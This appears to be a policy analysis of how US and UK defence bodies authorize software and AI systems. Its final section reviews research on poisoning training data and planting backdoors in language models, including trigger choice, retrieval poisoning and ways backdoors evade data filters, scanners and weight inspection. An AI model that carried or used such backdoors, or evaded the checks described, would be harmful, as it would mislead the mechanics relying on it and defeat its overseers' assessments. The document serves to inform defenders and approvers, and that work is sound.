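The Pentagon extended these ideas to all its systems with the construct it announced in September 2025. The Department of Defense's chart *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* maps each of the construct's five phases to steps of the RMF, which the construct was supposed to replace.

| Phase | What happens | RMF steps |
|---|---|---|
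| Design | A team selects requirements for security and for surviving an attack | Prepare, Categorize, Select |
| Build | Engineers meet the requirements and start sending data to the monitoring system | Implement |
| Test | Assessors evaluate the system and try to break into it if the risk is high | Assess |
| Onboard | A cybersecurity provider reviews the risk and connects the system fully, or partly with isolation and more review | Authorize |
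| Operations | Staff follow dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can disconnect a system | Monitor |

The most noticeable difference is the watch officer, who can act on a high risk at once instead of waiting for a new authorization decision. The chart also labels the continuous monitoring that begins in the fourth phase "enabling cATO", so cATO, once granted to only a few platforms, becomes something like the norm.

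The Department of War added ten tenets. Four of them (automation, continuous monitoring, DevSecOps, and security assessments informed by real threats) closely resemble the cATO criteria. Two aim to avoid duplicate work by inheriting shared services and reusing other organizations' assessments. The other four cover critical controls, training, the ability to keep operating under attack, and "operationalization", which means everyone involved can see the current risk.

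Practitioners liked the direction but had few details. The department had published a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan and the funding, according to AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, asked whether the change was only cosmetic, since the RMF had already been moving toward continuous monitoring.

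Rules for pipelines have since become firmer. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, directs the department's organizations to run secure, automated pipelines. According to ExecutiveGov, they must treat these pipelines as critical infrastructure that needs its own authorization, monitoring and protection.

The Army planned to go further with Project Gatekeeper, due to start on October 23. Lawrence (2026) explains in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that companies can submit code for an AI system to check in isolation, even before they have a contract. The Army aims to assess and accredit the code within minutes instead of months. Officials say the security requirements stay the same. But the Army may know much less about a vendor's team and pipeline than about its own, in which case approval depends more heavily on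 the scan.

### Ongoing authorization at civilian agencies

The most detailed public rules for keeping or losing a continuous approval come from CMS, the agency that runs the US health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. CMS used to reassess its systems every three years. Under CMS's *Ongoing Authorization (OA)*, a system can apply for the new program only if its ATO has at least six months left, assessors have examined its controls within the past year, and it runs entirely on the agency's Amazon cloud. The authorizing official and the system's business owner then sign an agreement.

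From that point, a dashboard refreshed daily tracks each system. CMS scores known flaws by multiplying a base value by one factor for the system's environment and another for how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. A total above 6,000 breaches the threshold. A separate score adds 45 points for each critical weakness awaiting repair, 30 for each high, 15 for each moderate and 10 for each low. An assessment older than 365 days counts as overdue unless the team has scheduled the next one, so people still examine each system periodically.

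CMS sorts systems into four tiers. Green means acceptable risk. A system with worsening trends or late repairs moves to yellow and needs a formal repair plan. If the plan fails, the system moves to red and executives review it. At black, CMS revokes the authorization and retires the system, and its owner has to go through the approval process again. This is much harsher than the Pentagon's return to the old ATO, and perhaps too harsh to be believable, because the owner of a system that pays hospitals knows CMS would hesitate to retire it.

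FedRAMP, which runs the cloud approvals that agencies share, is moving in the same direction. In March 2025 the General Services Administration announced FedRAMP 20x, which began with a pilot for low-risk cloud services. Providers show that they meet a list of key security indicators, using automated checks wherever possible, instead of describing every control in a long document. The maintenance agency could eventually get current evidence about its cloud company instead of an old report.

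### What the checks don't look for

An automated check finds only the problems its author thought of. If nobody writes a test for malicious text in a comment box, every release with that flaw will pass, perhaps several times a day. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert told AFCEA that leaders announce the end of checklists with each new framework, but that each framework then turns into controls, tests for the controls, and documents to prove the tests took place. A pipeline could easily become another checklist that runs faster. The pipeline is also an attractive target, because an intruder who controls it can have his own code approved. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM got in through its automated build process.

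Supporters reply that a cATO was never meant to rely on automation alone. The Department of Defense expects assessment plans to cover manual code review and an analysis of likely threats, and the yearly break-in attempt lets outsiders try attacks that no one wrote a test for. The department's software acquisition policy, reproduced in DAU's *Software Acquisition*, calls for additional testing alongside automated testing where appropriate. Harper reports that the newest instruction also requires developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and a human to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety.

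Human assessors also miss things and work from lists. When a team discovers a new kind of flaw, it can add a test that runs on every later release, while a traditional assessor might not return for three years. This is a convincing answer for ordinary software, provided the people doing the manual work have the time and independence to do it properly.

The case is less convincing for a model. A scanner can check software libraries against a catalog of known flaws, but no comparable catalog exists for weights. ATARC recommends alerts when, for example, a team takes more than 72 hours to detect an incident or more than 5% of users have elevated access. None of its recommended thresholds would trigger an alert if a retrained maintenance model began to suggest the wrong pump part, and neither would any of the scores at CMS. The agency could add a gate that tests each month's model on 500 maintenance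 questions and blocks it if accuracy drops. That would catch a bad batch of reports, but probably not a backdoor.

When DoD issued the second version of its AI guide in July 2025, it had not yet defined criteria for AI systems to obtain a cATO, and it doesn't seem to have published any since. A year later, its public library listed three documents on continuous authorization: the 2022 memo, the evaluation criteria and an implementation guide for DevSecOps. In August 2026, the Pentagon's AI office still referred AI teams to the general software criteria. Some policy memos are open only to people with a military access card, so unpublished criteria may exist.

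The September 2026 instruction fills part of the gap. According to Harper, the department's organizations must identify the risks of each use of AI, verify before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and keep monitoring those benchmarks in operation. They set the requirements for each use themselves. The maintenance agency could get a cATO for the software around its model under published rules, but its own staff would have to decide how many wrong answers about pumps should block a release.

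## The case for ending accreditation and making system owners answerable

Both American approaches rely on an official to approve either a system or the pipeline that updates it. Britain's Ministry of Defence came to see that approval as part of the problem. If the maintenance agency gets approval in June and someone finds a new weakness in the labeling software in September, the project leader and the software's vendor can both say that the official accepted the risk, and neither gains much by paying for a repair before the next assessment.

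Mark Parkin, who heads cyber security for Rolls-Royce's defence business, describes something similar in the company's *Protecting the supply chain*. He says the ministry meant to manage risk jointly with its suppliers, but they largely saw accreditation as "a risk transfer exercise". Once the government had signed, it carried much of the responsibility, and suppliers had little incentive to improve security until the accreditation expired, often several years later. This is one supplier's account, but it is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on suppliers. The complaint applies less to a continuous authorization, which an official can withdraw.

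The ministry also objected that teams often "bolted on" security at the end of a program, according to Defence Digital's *Secure by Design* (2023), a post from the ministry's technology arm. A 2020 audit found that the ministry's approach to security risk "does not work and is increasingly unsuitable for modern threats". The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2025), a staff briefing, quotes that line without naming the auditor or giving the reasoning, so it's hard to know how much weight it deserves.

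The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already been moving away from checklists. UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* quotes Helen L, who led technical assurance there, as saying that checklists work best "in a static environment, where threats don't change much". An agency that retrains its model every month does not have a static environment. The NCSC's alternative starts from the aim of a security measure and looks for evidence in proportion to the risk. Duncan A, in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, traces this approach to a 2021 white paper. A vendor could still exploit it by trying several evaluators and showing customers the most favourable report, so RISCS's academic report on the method, *Assurance by Principle* (2024), recommends that every new evaluation of a product refer to the earlier ones.

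### What the ministry stopped doing

The Ministry of Defence tried Secure by Design, its replacement for accreditation, on 40 programs for a year and launched it on July 28, 2023. It stopped accrediting new projects from that date, according to the ministry's *CyDR Defence Industry Cyber Security Assurance and Risk Balance Case processes*. Suppliers' systems with a current accreditation kept it until it expired, with no further involvement from the ministry's assessors.

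Two remaining parts of the old system ended in 2025. On May 19 the ministry dropped its requirement that suppliers register services that process its information, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notices (ISNs)* (2025). Later that year Secure by Design replaced the "risk balance case", which required teams to get consent from the ministry's senior information risk owner or a delegate before departing from security policy. In *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to Parliament on January 30, the minister Luke Pollard (2026) confirmed that Secure by Design had replaced accreditation, in line with NCSC guidance.

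The ministry no longer accredits systems, but it wants independent certification of the companies that supply them. Logiq's *DART Accreditation and What MOD Assurance Looks Like in 2026*, by a British security firm, explains that the ministry gives each contract a cyber risk level from 0 to 3. Since March 2026 it has accepted a Defence Cyber Certification at the right level as evidence that a supplier meets the matching controls. It has also asked all its suppliers to reach level 0 by December 31, 2026, according to Infinum's *Every MOD Supplier Needs DCC Level 0 By December*. These certificates cover the whole organization, so one for the maintenance agency's cloud company would give no information about the model.

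Old habits also persist. The engineering consultancy Cundall celebrates its assessment in *UK offices awarded Secure by Design first line assessment* (2025), much as a supplier might once have celebrated accreditation.

### Seven principles

The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) sets out the approach as seven principles. If the maintenance agency were part of British defence, they would apply roughly like this:

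| Principle | In the maintenance project |
|---|---|
| Understand and define context | Write down who will use the model, which reports it needs, what suppliers do and how much risk is tolerable |
| Plan the security activities | Appoint and fund a security lead, choose a method of assessing risk, schedule tests |
| Implement continuous risk management | Keep a register with a named owner for each risk, such as poisoned labels, and review it at least every quarter |
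| Define security controls | Choose protections in proportion to the sensitivity of Secret reports |
| Engage and manage the supply chain | Put security duties into the contracts for the cloud and the labeling software |
| Assure, verify and test | Show that the protections work before any reports go in, and again before mechanics get access |
| Enable through life management | Reassess the risks as the model, its flaws and the threats change, until the agency disposes of it |

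Most of this would be familiar to an American assessor, and the ministry even suggests NIST's SP 800-53 as a source of controls. The main difference from American practice is who makes the decision.

### Who answers for what

The senior responsible owner (SRO) bears most of the responsibility and answers for the system's security throughout the project. She decides how much risk the project may run, known as its risk appetite, with the ministry's own statements as a minimum standard. According to the ministry's 2025 briefing, she also signs off on risk and is the last person to sign the security documents. The delivery team leader has to convince her and an assessor that the remaining risks fall within the risk appetite. Once the model is in service, a capability owner operates it and must keep reassessing the risks on her behalf.

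Suppliers are responsible under contract for their part of the risk, though they don't accept it on the ministry's behalf. The ministry's commercial officers must write contracts that include security requirements for the life of the system, a right to terminate after a breach, and penalties. These terms give the cloud company a good reason to be careful, but they don't affect the developer of the base model, which has no contract with the agency.

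The ministry uses a scheme from auditing that has three lines of defence. The delivery team is the first line, specialist assessors are the second, and auditors are the third. The assessors took over the role of the old accreditors, and Defence Digital promised that they would give independent opinions at key stages of a program. But they have lost the accreditors' main power because, as Logiq explains, they point out risks but don't decide whether a system is secure. The ministry also offers their assessments only for "selected projects".

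### What takes the place of the ATO

The nearest equivalent to an ATO is the SRO's own acceptance of the risk. The team tracks its security work in an online tool, and once the SRO is satisfied, a Statement of Assurance records the position for others to read. Logiq's *MOD Secure by Design* (2026) stresses that the statement is neither an accreditation nor a security certificate. Logiq is well placed to know, because it helped the ministry develop the tool and later won a contract to help implement the whole approach.

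Under the Ministry of Defence rules, the team must deal with any failure to meet its security requirements, such as the labelers' shared password, before the system can handle the ministry's data. Training uses that data, so the team should find the password problem before the first patrol report goes in, well before late May. The SRO then has to decide what counts as dealing with it. She could insist on new software and lose three weeks, or accept a nightly comparison of the labels with the previous day's copy if she judges that the remaining risk is within the appetite she set. A risk beyond that appetite would have to go to someone more senior. An assessor who thinks the comparison is too weak can tell her so, but can't stop her from accepting it.

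### Extra rules for AI

The ministry has brought back some approval from above for AI. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) makes Secure by Design compulsory for AI and adds duties that don't apply to ordinary software. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. Each part's executive board must also send a yearly statement, with evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

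Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The organization running the project can approve minor and moderate risks or delegate that decision. Major risks need ministry-level oversight, for example from the investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Ethical risk includes vulnerability to attack, because one of the ministry's five ethical principles is reliability, which covers security.

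The maintenance model would probably rate as moderate, since a mechanic can usually spot bad advice about a pump. The agency itself could then approve the model, so the rating would add little outside scrutiny. A model that helped select targets would probably be treated differently because the ministry gives special attention to AI involved in the use of force.

The rating also depends on the risk that remains if the protections work as intended. That makes sense for locks and passwords, because an assessor can test their effect. It is a bit circular for backdoors, because a team that believes its tests would have found one will rate the risk as low, and the decision then stays with people close to the project.

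JSP 936 is more demanding about evidence. The agency would have to:

- record where its data came from, from collection until the model takes it in;
- keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification;
- give the model at least the classification of its reports, and consider a higher one because it combines so many of them;
- analyze the risk of poisoning as early as practicable;
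- test each retrained model for old behavior as well as new, in case it has lost an ability it had before;
- monitor the model's performance in use, with an expert checking its output where it supports risky decisions.

Before reusing somebody else's model, the risk owner must also be satisfied that she has enough information about its assumptions and known weaknesses. The ministry wants documented provenance for all training data, including data from third parties. Read strictly, this would rule out almost any language model trained on the public web. But a team may adapt a requirement it can't meet if it assesses and manages the extra risk, and the cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point". The agency would most likely record that it doesn't know what went into the base model, and the SRO would accept that. An American official would lack much the same evidence.

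A June 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarized in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that contracts do not yet have concrete terms for the duties to monitor a model's performance and to show after each modification that it still behaves acceptably. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory.

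### The ministry's own list of problems

The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book*, published in April 2025, invites companies and academics to help with four problems the ministry hadn't solved. It admits that the ministry has neither the capacity nor the expertise to investigate them all.

The first is skills. Policy assumes that everyone involved is qualified, but the ministry was still asking what a qualified person should know and how to measure it. Parkin points out that a small central team used to do the accrediting, whereas every program now has to recruit its own security staff. Outside help may also be scarce, since Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found limits on both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

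The second problem is that people often can't get the information they need. A supplier may withhold details of its technology because of export controls or to protect its intellectual property. The ministry may withhold its threat analysis because an adversary could use it. If the ministry pushes too hard for openness, some suppliers may stop working with it. An owner can therefore be answerable for a risk that she isn't allowed to understand fully.

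The third concerns the earliest stage of a project, when it's hard to design in security because a military system may be no more than a sentence about what users need. The ministry also concedes that cyber security "will always be a secondary goal" for military equipment. This is probably true, but it is awkward for a policy that asks the people delivering the equipment to judge its security.

The last problem is that some systems stay in service for decades, and later engineers may not know the assumptions behind the original design. The maintenance agency could have this problem much sooner. If the data scientist who excluded one depot's unreliable reports leaves after a year, her successor may put them back.

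Other evidence on progress is thin. Jonathan Leach, a senior official in the ministry's own assessment service, wrote in *Secure by Design* (2025) that the policy "didn't completely answer the users' questions", so his team had written new guidance. Defence Digital's *Secure by Design* (2025), a review after two years, reports significant progress but gives no figures. Guidehouse's *Defence AI readiness* reports that in early 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee noted that the ministry had missed several targets in its digital strategy and concluded that cultural change would take longer than planned. That finding was about digital work in general, but Secure by Design depends heavily on cultural change.

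### Owners who assess themselves

The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design (SbD) Resources Workshop* (2025) states that the SRO "does not need to be cyber qualified". It also introduces a government-wide self-assessment tracker, in which teams answer questions with "Yes", "No" or "N/A". The "Yes" answers, some of which carry extra weight, produce a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Teams can add notes on their evidence but don't have to link to documents. A project leader eager to go live on June 1 might answer "Yes" to a question about access control while his labelers still shared a password, and an SRO without technical training might not notice.

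American rules forbid authorizing officials from owning the systems they authorize for this reason. The British government also seems wary of unchecked self-assessment. According to UK Government Security, independent reviewers verify each organization's self-assessment under GovAssure, the government's scheme for reviewing how departments manage cyber risk.

The ministry replies that owners assess their own systems with help and scrutiny from others. In its 2025 briefing, it tells projects to employ a security consultant so that a team judging its own work doesn't cut corners. Teams must show their test results to assessors and their risk registers to auditors, and a program must show it is ready on cyber security when it seeks money from the investment committee. Supporters can add that accreditors also relied largely on evidence from the team, and that an SRO who knows she will answer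 for a breach has more reason to ask hard questions than an official who signs and moves on to the next system.

This is a fair reply for failures that come to light quickly. If someone steals reports through the shared password in July, everyone will know whose decision it was. But a backdoor might stay hidden for years, by which time the SRO may have another job, and she could honestly say that every test had passed. For such risks, personal accountability is a weak incentive, and an outside reviewer with time to look is worth more. Neither the ministry's two-year review nor its description of the second-line service states what share of projects get such a reviewer.

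## Can poisoned data or a backdoor be found before a model is approved?

The three views differ on who should decide, but they all depend on assessors being able to tell a sound model from a tampered one. Assessors can detect ordinary malicious code fairly well. To find poisoned data or a backdoor, they can examine the training data, question the model or inspect its weights. Each of these methods catches some attackers but cannot reliably catch a careful one.

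### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can poison pretraining, the first round of training on general text, through web pages that the developer will collect. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined 10 popular datasets and described two ways to ensure that they include planted examples. Many datasets are lists of web addresses rather than fixed files, so a page can change after the publisher has checked it. Some datasets come from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, so an attacker can make a change just before the snapshot, too late for moderators to reverse it. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. They supplied integrity checks for the most popular download tool and suggested delaying new edits or taking snapshots in random order.

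Fine-tuning is harder to reach, since it takes an insider, an intruder or a contractor who delivers samples from outside.

Many systems also use retrieval. When a mechanic asks about a pump, the software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. Anyone who can file a report can poison this step, for example with a false service bulletin that the search is likely to find. Retrieval poisoning doesn't change the model's weights, so inspecting the model won't reveal it, and an assessor can't check reports filed after the assessment ends. It is easier to fix than a poisoned model, because the agency only has to delete the bulletin rather than retrain or replace the model.

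A closed network makes backdoors harder to use because the trigger has to reach the model's input. An insider could type it, or it could arrive in a document. An attacker could also choose a trigger that will appear in normal use, such as a date, a place name or a pump's part number. The attacker then needs no access to the network, provided the goal is to make the model give bad advice rather than to steal data.

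### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. This would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

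The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of three or four novels, and made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters.

The number 250 applies to a very simple behavior, and a backdoor that recommends the wrong part for one pump might take more. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. These experiments therefore don't demonstrate the whole attack from web page to finished assistant, but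 size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They needed about the same number of poisoned samples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. The maintenance agency therefore can't assume that a few hundred poisoned reports would have no effect among its 200,000.

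### Examining the data

The obvious defense is to have people or software check the training data and remove anything suspicious. This works against crude attacks, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed an attack that leaves almost no visible trace in the data. They instructed a model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or detectably favored it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a prompt asking what an API is.

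Models trained on these answers still developed a preference for the target, even when a different company's model had written them. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defenses applied to the training data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model given the target and the exact attack method removed suspicious samples. In another, a model rewrote every answer. Audits that questioned the finished model sometimes revealed a problem, though less often when the preference depended on a trigger.

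The main tests used training sets in which every sample was poisoned, and few attackers could arrange that. The share of poisoned samples mattered more than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. A plausible explanation, from a reader's comment under the forum post *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, is that clean data almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to remove the trigger's effect. A general preference for one country affects many answers, so ordinary samples counteract it.

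Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

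Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous. Every list involves both the number task and the name Michael, and training tends to attach the behavior to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so only the name is left to explain it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the behavior that a model picks up:

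L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they closely match the poisoned ones, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated (q = 0). The researchers picked the constants to illustrate the effect, so the good match with the experiment isn't independent evidence, but the formula does explain why the kind of clean data matters.

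This could easily mislead the maintenance agency. Suppose a contractor delivers 5,000 samples from one depot, each with the depot's code at the top. The security staff fine-tune a test model on that batch, find nothing wrong and accept it. A model later trained on the batch together with similar samples from other depots may learn a backdoor that responds to the depot's code. To detect it, the staff would have to test a model trained on the whole mixture. They could also remove the codes, as removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in the German experiment. However, mechanics may need to know which depot a report came from.

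The experiments used small models, and nearly all the language-model runs trained only a small set of added weights. Clean data isn't always necessary, since another small model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

### Questioning the model

An agency that can't trust its inspection of the data can test the finished model. Suppose the staff ask it 10,000 randomly chosen questions and find no bad answers. If the model fails on a share f of all questions, the chance that n random questions all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. This equals 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If mechanics ask 1,000 questions a day, they should get a bad answer no more than about once every three days.

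That is useful information about accidental flaws and some deliberate ones. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that poisoning doesn't need a trigger, so methods that search for triggers can't find all of it. But if a model gives bad answers without a trigger, a tester can find them by asking about the right subject and recognizing the flaw.

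The 3/n rule assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in real use. An attacker who chooses a trigger breaks that assumption on purpose. With 125 trillion possible three-word triggers, 10,000 tests of 100 random words each would have about one chance in 125 million of including the attacker's trigger. For a 95% chance of including it, the agency would need nearly 4 trillion tests. Testing with realistic questions would make the odds even worse, because the attacker can pick a phrase that no mechanic would write. The model could fail on fewer than 0.03% of ordinary questions and on 100% of questions containing the trigger.

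A tester may not have to guess the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger is often enough. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. When the trigger is a concept, an even wider range of inputs can work. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained a backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it.

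But an attacker can train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. When Souly and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models such phrases, the models mostly ignored them. A tester therefore can't rely on near matches to reveal a backdoor if the attacker has prepared for them.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical inspection of a model's weights can find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount.

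The proof has two parts, which differ in what the bank can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier by using a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. The backdoored classifier checks whether the insignificant digits contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. Seeing some of the company's doctored applications wouldn't help it make new ones. This part assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of the world's computer security already depends on.

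If the bank also has the weights, it might notice the added part of the model that checks signatures. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result that covers fewer models. The company follows the training method the bank asked for, on data the bank supplied, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Even someone with the weights and all the training data then can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one in any reasonable amount of time. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features and simple networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) or finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

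Neither part settles whether the maintenance agency could find a backdoor in its model. The agency has the weights of a large language model, which is much more complicated than the models in the second part. The main question the theorem leaves open is whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in such a model, trained in the usual way. It also leaves open whether the hidden backdoors in the second part would survive further training. The signature backdoors can survive it, so an agency shouldn't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

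The theorem concerns a dishonest developer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only plants data is in a weaker position. If poisoned examples can teach a model when to misbehave, then a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this, as no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

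The argument is convincing, but it doesn't help much before approval, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the agency would probably get those only after an attack. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

### What scanners find

Most attackers probably won't use cryptography, and the best scanners now do quite well against simpler backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built one that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include pieces of the poisoned data. It then picks out recurring strings and scores them by how the model reacts. A likely trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes its output more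 predictable, and changes its usual answers. Finally, the scanner tries the ten highest-scoring strings and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produces insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% by the exact version of the 3/n rule. Even at a 5% rate, about 85% of alarms would be false if one model in 100 had a backdoor.

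The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs the model's files and looks for fixed triggers. The paper recommends using it as one defense among several. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a model whose trigger was a subject rather than a phrase: an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used a simpler sampling method than the full scanner, but it suggests that such triggers leak much less than fixed ones.

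Another kind of scan examines a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights of two small models for statistical traces and correctly named part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew where the scan looked and trained the model to evade it, the scan succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better scan might find them, though attackers could then adapt to that scan too.

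Hughes and colleagues tested detection on a larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. Their best method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and it came first in 14 of 28 test settings and among the top three in 17. Three methods that had to search for the trigger without a list never found it. Some models also misbehaved in response to so many different tokens that the real trigger didn't stand out, though an agency might reject such a model anyway, whether or not it had a backdoor.

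US intelligence has probably studied this problem longer than any other government body. Its research agency, IARPA, announced the TrojAI program in 2019, in which teams submitted detectors to run on models they hadn't seen. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), four detectors separated backdoored language models from clean ones perfectly, but all the backdoors in that test worked more than 95% of the time. In a test of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. This matters because an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works half the time.

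TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that resemble planted backdoors and cause false alarms. For example, an image model might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them. Even when a detector correctly identifies a backdoor, Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure of removing it completely without damaging the model. They call large language models an "unsolved security challenge", and the program didn't test any with more than 7 billion parameters.

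Detection gets easier once the trigger appears. In TrojAI, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals ranked triggered inputs above clean ones 93.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, but they had to be trained on labeled examples of the trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks prompts while a model is in use. It works with models whose fine-tuning is stored in a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. In a test on 12,475 prompts of each kind, it rejected 98.49% of backdoored prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. At 1,000 legitimate questions a day, the maintenance agency would wrongly reject about 34. That may be tolerable if mechanics can consult a manual instead, but this kind of check protects the agency after approval and doesn't show whether an official should approve the model.

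### What would settle the question

A convincing test would resemble TrojAI's, in which detectors run on models that the detectors' builders have never seen. The models would be as large as those governments want to deploy, and the people planting the backdoors would know how every detector works. By the 3/n rule, a detector would have to catch all of 300 backdoors to establish a miss rate below 1%, and pass all of 300 clean models to establish a false-alarm rate below 1%. The result would hold only for the kinds of backdoor in the test. A mathematical answer would last longer, because it wouldn't depend on the scanners available at the time. If someone extended the theorem to large language models trained in the usual way, agencies would know that inspection can't protect them from a dishonest developer.

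For now, supporters of independent approval must concede that an official can't certify a model as free of backdoors. She can require the package to name the scans that assessors ran and the kinds of trigger those scans would miss, so that she at least knows what she is accepting. Reese and colleagues give some support to independent approval by recommending that organizations set up a dedicated red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before critical use.

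Under continuous authorization, a scanner can check every month's model, which human assessors would struggle to do. But passing the scan rules out only the backdoors the scanner can recognize, and an insider who sees which models pass can keep adjusting his poisoned samples. The scanner must also check the model after it has trained on all the data together, because checking each new batch separately could miss the effect that Clarke and colleagues found.

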